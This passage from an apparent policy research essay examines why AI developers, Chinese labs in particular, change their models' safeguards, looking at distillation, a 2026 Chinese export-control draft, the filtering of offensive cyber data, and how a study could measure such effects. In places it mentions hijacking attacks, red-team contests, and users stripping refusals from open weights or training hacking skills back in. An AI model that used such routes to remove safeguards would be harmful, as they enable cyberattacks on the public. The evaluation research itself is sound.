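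Whether money is necessary depends on how strong the safeguards have to be. Z.ai trained a model that refused most openly malicious requests and withstood every public hijacking attack in CAISI's test, so a company with $105 million in revenue can build safeguards that strong. It could also afford to delay its next model for safety testing. No small company has matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's results against 1,500 attacks, but FAR.AI's leaderboard compared only four companies, all of them large. Testing a few small developers' closed models with the same attacks would show whether a small company can afford that level of protection.

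Money might strengthen safeguards on average without being necessary or sufficient for them, just as smoking causes lung cancer although some smokers never get it and some people who never smoked do. Some results fit this. On F5 Labs' index, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 83.68 for security in July 2026, against 46.58 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Nvidia is far richer, and both companies publish their weights. But GLM-5.2 was also the more capable model, scoring 51% on F5's capability measure against Nemotron's 38%. F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* ranks GLM-5.2 fourth of 31 models on capability and 24th on security.

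Two companies are too few to establish an average effect, and another Nvidia model was the easiest to break in Gray Swan's contest. The differences within Google and within Alibaba are stronger evidence because each comparison involves a single company, so wealth doesn't vary. They suggest that a company's choices about what to protect matter at least as much as its wealth, once it has enough money to train a leading model.

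### Distillation

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model, could explain how a company gets a capable model without strong safeguards. Refusals don't teach skills, so the developer may discard them. The new model would then learn many of the old model's skills but little about which requests to refuse. The system-level safeguards around the old model wouldn't carry over at all, because they are separate programs.

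American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of this, but there is little public evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The article gives no evidence from him for this. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at Graphistry, a security software company, suggested GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

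The Decoder itself argues that Kimi K3's results match what distillation from a filtered model would produce. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly on exploit development, where it gained full control of the target in none of 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the leading American models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill.

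Other explanations fit the scores equally well. Exploit development is among the hardest tasks in these tests, and any model several months behind would struggle with it. GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3 and also never gained full control. The comparison used the newest American models, so a fairer test would use older ones that match Kimi K3's general ability. If those did much better at exploits, Kimi K3's weakness would look specific to hacking, which would give the distillation account some support. The government assessment that produced the scores, by UK AISI / CAISI, doesn't mention distillation.

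The two accusations also rely on opposite patterns. Kimi K3's weak hacking results are said to be a sign of distillation, while Graphistry raised the possibility that GLM-5.2 was distilled after finding that it performed about as well as leading American models on security investigations. If strong and weak hacking skills both count as evidence of distillation, neither is much evidence, though both companies might have distilled from different models and in different ways.

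Even proof that a model was distilled would not explain its safeguards. Its developer can pass on the original model's refusals by keeping them in the training data, or discard them and add its own refusal training afterwards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. If Graphistry is right about where its abilities came from, either it also acquired some of the American models' tendency to refuse, or Z.ai trained it to refuse.

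Distillation may matter more because it lowers costs. It could let a company reach a dangerous level of ability sooner and more cheaply than its rivals did, before it has built the teams and filters they had when they reached that level. The company would still decide whether to release the model without them.

Researchers could test the direct effect by training two copies of one open-weight model on a closed model's answers, with the refusals removed for the second copy, and then giving both the same safety training. If the second copy still complied with harmful requests more often, distillation without refusals would have a lasting effect. If the two behaved alike, the developer's own safety training would be the better explanation for weak safeguards.

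## Before-and-after comparisons around new rules and warnings

Developers differ in so many ways that comparing them at one moment rarely isolates a cause. Another approach is to follow the same developers over time. A company's nationality stays the same from one quarter to the next, and its wealth and habits usually change slowly, so these factors are unlikely to explain a sudden improvement in its safeguards after a new rule. But other events in the same months might have caused the improvement.

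### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Suppose testers measure compliance with harmful requests before and after a new Chinese rule, and include open-weight models from countries without the rule.

| Invented compliance rates | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models (exposed to the rule) | 95% | 65% | −30 points |
| Other open-weight models (not exposed) | 80% | 65% | −15 points |

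It would be tempting to credit the rule with all 30 points. But compliance also fell by 15 points among models that the rule didn't reach, perhaps because researchers had published a better way to train refusals. Difference-in-differences subtracts that change:

estimated effect = (65 − 95) − (65 − 80) = −15 points.

The method assumes that without the rule, compliance among the Chinese models would also have fallen by 15 points, to 80% (the parallel trends assumption). Nobody can observe whether it would have. If Chinese developers were already catching up and their rate would have fallen by 25 points anyway, the rule accounts for only 5 points of the drop.

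The assumption is also ambiguous when the groups start at different levels. The unexposed models' rate fell by 15 points, which is also a 19% fall from its starting level and a 54% fall in the odds of compliance. If the Chinese rate had followed the same trend, it would have reached 80%, 77% or 90%, depending on the scale, and the estimated effect is then 15, 12 or 25 points. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, and look for comparison models that start at a similar level.

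Earlier measurements help to check the parallel trends assumption. It would be plausible if both groups' rates had fallen by about the same amount in each of the previous four quarters. This check requires more than one measurement from before the rule.

### The draft and the releases around it

Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their models' hacking ability after China proposed an export ban. China's commerce and science ministries published the proposal, Announcement No. 48, on 16 October 2026. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

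According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban would cover AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the technology meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Companies would need a licence to export the weights or source code of the largest models, or AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities and exceed certain benchmarks.

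Most of this was not yet law when the new models came out. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the bans, licences and exemptions were all still proposals, and that only a duty to register exports of the listed technologies applied from 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for such a duty in earlier revisions of the list. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights.

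| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
| 12 August | Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen3.8 flagship |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and delays its weights by two weeks |
| 16 October | The ministries publish the draft, and registration begins |
| 24 October | Moonshot AI announces Kimi K3.1 Pro, with hacking data removed from its training |
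| 4 November | Tencent releases Hy4, trained only on defensive cyber data |
| 15 November | Public comments on the draft close |
| 16 November | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max, with offensive data filtered out and no published weights |

The three developers describe similar changes. Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the text and practice environments it used for training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Alibaba said it filtered out offensive cyber data but kept what a model needs to detect and fix vulnerabilities, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026).

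The evidence that these changes worked comes mostly from the companies. Tencent relied on its own security specialists, who found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Alibaba also relied on its own experts. Moonshot AI gave benchmark scores, but nobody outside the company had verified them at launch. Gray Swan later tested whether attackers could hijack Kimi K3.1 Pro, not whether the model can hack.

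### Whether the draft caused the change

The dates make it hard to attribute the changes in training data to the draft alone. Moonshot AI announced its model eight days after the ministries published the proposal. In that time, it would have had to filter the data, train a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters and test it against an unfiltered version, so it almost certainly decided to filter before the proposal came out. Tencent had 19 days and Alibaba had 31, which also seems too little time to change training data.

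But the companies may have known about the draft before it was published. In a question-and-answer statement reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry said it had heard the views of major companies before publishing the draft. It didn't name the companies or say when it heard from them. If the talks took place in the summer, Moonshot AI could have begun filtering in response.

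This also complicates the best-known counterexample. Two months before the draft appeared, Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI says that, as far as he knows, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. The delay could mean that Chinese developers were becoming more careful without the draft, but if the ministry was already consulting companies in August, Z.ai might have been responding to the same pressure.

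Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but gave selected security partners early access and added refusals of malicious requests as precautions. Z.ai was therefore strengthening its model's cyber skills in August, while Moonshot AI, Tencent and Alibaba were limiting theirs by November. This contrast is some evidence that something changed in between, though those three developers might also have chosen to limit theirs in August.

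Rising capability is a plausible cause unrelated to the draft. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, the benchmark of browser attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside tester Irregular, describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks. Moonshot AI said it did the filtering because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". American companies had restricted their own models at a similar stage.

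The United States was also putting pressure on Chinese developers. The Decoder reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distillation and of having access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) lists potential US sanctions among the Chinese industry's worries and notes that Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud service. Axios wrote in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. A Chinese company that wants American customers would have reason to limit its models' hacking ability even if Beijing had proposed nothing.

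Difference-in-differences would remove the effect of rising capability if capability rose equally fast in both groups and developers everywhere reacted to it in the same way. American threats fell mainly on Chinese developers, and open-weight developers elsewhere did not face them, so the threats' effect would remain in the estimate and make the Chinese draft look more effective than it was.

The draft's AI entries target hacking, and its biomedicine entries cover laboratory techniques, not chatbots. If the draft were the only cause, we would expect new cyber precautions but no particular change in biology. But Tencent said it had also designed Hy4 to limit help with harmful biological research, and Alibaba added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. This suggests a wider concern about dangerous capabilities, although a company that sets up a safety team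 because of a cyber rule might give it biology work too.

The terms of the draft also provide mixed evidence. The draft would ban technology based on what it can do, and removable refusals don't change that, so we would expect a company worried about the ban to remove the ability itself. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that classification may depend on whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for sensitive targets, in which case the ban might not cover a general-purpose model. The ministry also promised near-automatic licences for open-source releases of the restricted technologies. The legal pressure to filter may therefore have been weak for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

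The draft probably didn't start the change, although earlier talks with the ministry may have contributed to it. Records of when each company began filtering its data, and of which companies the ministry consulted and when, would help settle this. Tencent has promised a report on Hy4's safety testing, which could show when Tencent began filtering.

### Alibaba's decision to keep the weights

Alibaba's decision not to publish Qwen4-Max's weights looks like a response to the draft if we consider only its two latest releases. In August, Alibaba published the weights of a flagship model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Then the draft came out, which would require a licence to export the weights of any model with at least 2 trillion parameters. In November, Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max, which is the same size, private.

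Alibaba's longer release history weakens this reading. The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* shows that Alibaba also kept its flagship closed in September 2025. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026) reports that the August release was the first time Alibaba had published the weights of a Max-level model. The August release was therefore the exception, and in November Alibaba returned to its usual practice of keeping its flagship closed.

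Alibaba could also have had commercial reasons for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports that Alibaba will publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models and sell access to the largest one through its own cloud services. The draft could still have strengthened the case for doing so, because the ministry said that letting foreign customers use a restricted model online would not count as exporting it.

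The draft may at first have had the opposite effect on other developers. It would exempt technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot AI promised Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, while the ministries were still taking comments. If other developers also hurried, a comparison of October with December would show more open releases after the draft, even if the final rule later led to fewer.

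### Removing an ability and refusing to use it

A before-and-after study also has to measure the right outcome. Moonshot AI, Tencent and Alibaba say they limited what their models can do, and a test that counts refusals could miss those limits completely.

| Invented model | Requests refused | Success rate when it tries | Successful attacks | Successful attacks after a user removes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
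| Skilled, often refuses | 60 | 90% | 36 | 90 |
| Less skilled, never refuses | 0 | 36% | 36 | 36 |

The less skilled model looks far worse because it complies 100% of the time, compared with 40% for the other model, although an attacker gets 36 successful attacks from either. Once a user strips out the refusals, the less skilled model is much safer. Filtering training data gives open-weight models this advantage, but someone with enough hacking data and computing power could remove it too by training the missing skill back in.

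Moonshot AI's own figures show how large such a reduction can be. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal benchmark for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points and doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The unfiltered version was close to the maximum score, so a harder benchmark might have shown a bigger gap.

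Moonshot AI's filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, so comparing only those two releases could wrongly suggest that the filtering had failed. The company could avoid this error because it also had a similar model trained without the filter. Comparing the filtered model with that one gives good evidence of what the filter did, if the company reported the results accurately, but it doesn't help explain why the company chose to filter.

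Keeping defensive skills while removing offensive ones may be difficult. Z.ai rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding vulnerabilities, and the model's ability to exploit them more than doubled on ExploitBench. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this increase as unintended. Alibaba and Tencent both kept training data on finding flaws. If finding and exploiting flaws depend on similar skills, their models may have kept more offensive ability than the companies intended. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering offers a good balance of cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk.

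Testers should report refusals and hacking success separately, and compare hacking success with general coding ability. If a new model is much better at coding but barely better at exploiting vulnerabilities, the developer has probably limited its hacking ability. If the model improves at both and refuses more often, the developer has relied on refusal training or filters.

### Laws with dates that researchers know in advance

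The Chinese draft surprised outside researchers, who had no chance to run a matching set of tests beforehand. They have more notice of some coming laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and audits under Illinois law are due to begin in 2028.

New York's law will be hard to study. California's SB 53 already binds the largest developers, so a test in early 2027 could detect at most what New York's law adds. Companies have also long known when the law takes effect and may have made their changes in 2026. If a developer improved a model in summer 2026 to prepare for January, a comparison of December with February would not show the improvement.

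Illinois may offer a better opportunity, because an outside audit could put more pressure on companies than a framework they write and check themselves. Researchers who began testing in early 2027 would also have at least four quarterly measurements before 2028. But companies covered by a state law tend to sell nationwide, so researchers can't compare Illinois models with Ohio models and would have to use developers too small for the law to cover for comparison.

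The final version of China's export list would be another opportunity for a before-and-after comparison, but the ministries haven't given a date for it. Testing would have to start well before the final version and continue at regular intervals.

### Why size thresholds do not help much yet

Laws that apply only above a certain size can be studied with a different design, regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. A developer with $510 million in revenue is probably much like one with $490 million, except that California requires only the larger one to publish a safety framework. If, across many such companies, the share publishing frameworks were much higher just above $500 million than just below it, the law would be the likely cause.

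This design needs many developers near the line. Suppose that compliance varies by 20 points (one standard deviation) from developer to developer for other reasons, and that the law lowers it by 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, we would need about

2 × (2.8 × 20 / 15)² ≈ 28

developers on each side. That is the optimistic figure, because it assumes that compliance doesn't otherwise change with size. Fewer than 28 companies in the world train leading models, and hardly any of them are close to a legal threshold.

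China's proposed thresholds show how few models are available for comparison. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Only three Chinese models since mid-2024, each from a different company, had reached the threshold of 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B count as one model here because Alibaba's Qwen team describes the first as the hosted version of the second's published weights. Qwen3.8 is 20% above the threshold and Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is 40% above, so neither is very close to it.

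Developers could also choose their side of this cutoff by designing models to stay just under 2 trillion parameters, as ChinaTalk warns. The models just below the cutoff would then come disproportionately from companies that wanted to avoid the rule, and those companies might have weaker safeguards for the same reason. A cluster of models at 1.9 trillion parameters would show that companies were reacting to the threshold, but comparing models on either side of it would no longer isolate the rule's effect.

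A model below 2 trillion parameters might still need a licence. The draft also covers models that rank in the world's top ten on measures including overall performance, usage and safety, so a developer could in principle come under the rule because its model was unusually safe. Because there are three alternative tests, one of them open to interpretation, no clear cutoff separates the models the rule covers from those it doesn't.

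Growing companies will eventually cross some thresholds. If Z.ai's revenue keeps doubling every year from $105 million in 2025, it will pass California's $500 million threshold in 2028, when it reaches about $840 million. Researchers could then compare Z.ai's safeguards before and after, but they would have only one company to study, and its growth could also explain any change.

### A study that could separate some of the causes

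Difference-in-differences is more promising because it compares each developer with its own past, so lasting differences between developers cancel out. A workable study could follow a fixed panel of twelve developers that publish weights. Six could be Chinese (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Z.ai) and six from elsewhere (Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI). If the change in compliance between two dates varies by 10 points from developer to developer for unrelated reasons, the standard error of the estimate is

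10 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 5.8 points.

An effect of 15 points would be 2.6 times that. There are 924 ways to choose six developers from twelve, so if the labels were random, the chance that all six Chinese developers improved more than all the others would be 1 in 924. That result would be far stronger evidence than current comparisons can give, since the lowest chance they can reach is 1 in 10 or 1 in 35.

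At every date, the testers should add each developer's most capable new open-weight model to the panel, because a new rule can't change weights that people have already downloaded, and any effect will appear in new releases. They should also retest one old set of weights from each developer. Its true compliance rate can't change, so if its score moves by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the test.

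Some developers will stop releasing the weights of their best models, as Alibaba did. Dropping these developers from the panel would bias the results, since the companies most worried about misuse may be the first to stop. The testers should instead test the closed models through the developers' services and report those results separately, because the services' filters may affect them.

Testers should keep the requests private and unchanged, using the mix of malicious, technical and harmless requests and the matched configurations described earlier. Anything they send to a company's service could end up in its training data, so they should reserve half of the requests for models they run on their own machines. They should also keep the attacks and the grader the same. But developers will learn to block old attacks, so testers should also try new ones at each date and report those results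 separately. Otherwise a fall in compliance might mean only that the attacks had become well known.

Testing every three months on fixed dates would show whether the two groups were following parallel trends before a rule was introduced, and whether any change began with the first rumours, the draft or the final text. It would also prevent testers from choosing dates that suited their argument.

The team should publish its plan before the first test. The plan should name the developers, the main outcome and the scale for comparing changes, and say how the team will choose new models and handle missing ones. It should also list the events that could count as the start of a rule. Otherwise, researchers could choose the event after seeing the results, crediting the Chinese draft if compliance fell in October or an American threat if it fell in August.

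Even this study couldn't fully separate the effects of a Chinese rule from those of American sanctions if both arrived in the same quarter. The plan could include predictions about how those effects would differ. A cyber export rule should change results on hacking more than results on fraud or biology, and should matter most to developers with models above its thresholds. Sanctions should matter most to developers with many American customers, whatever the size of their models. With only six Chinese developers, these comparisons would be rough, but they could provide evidence against either explanation.
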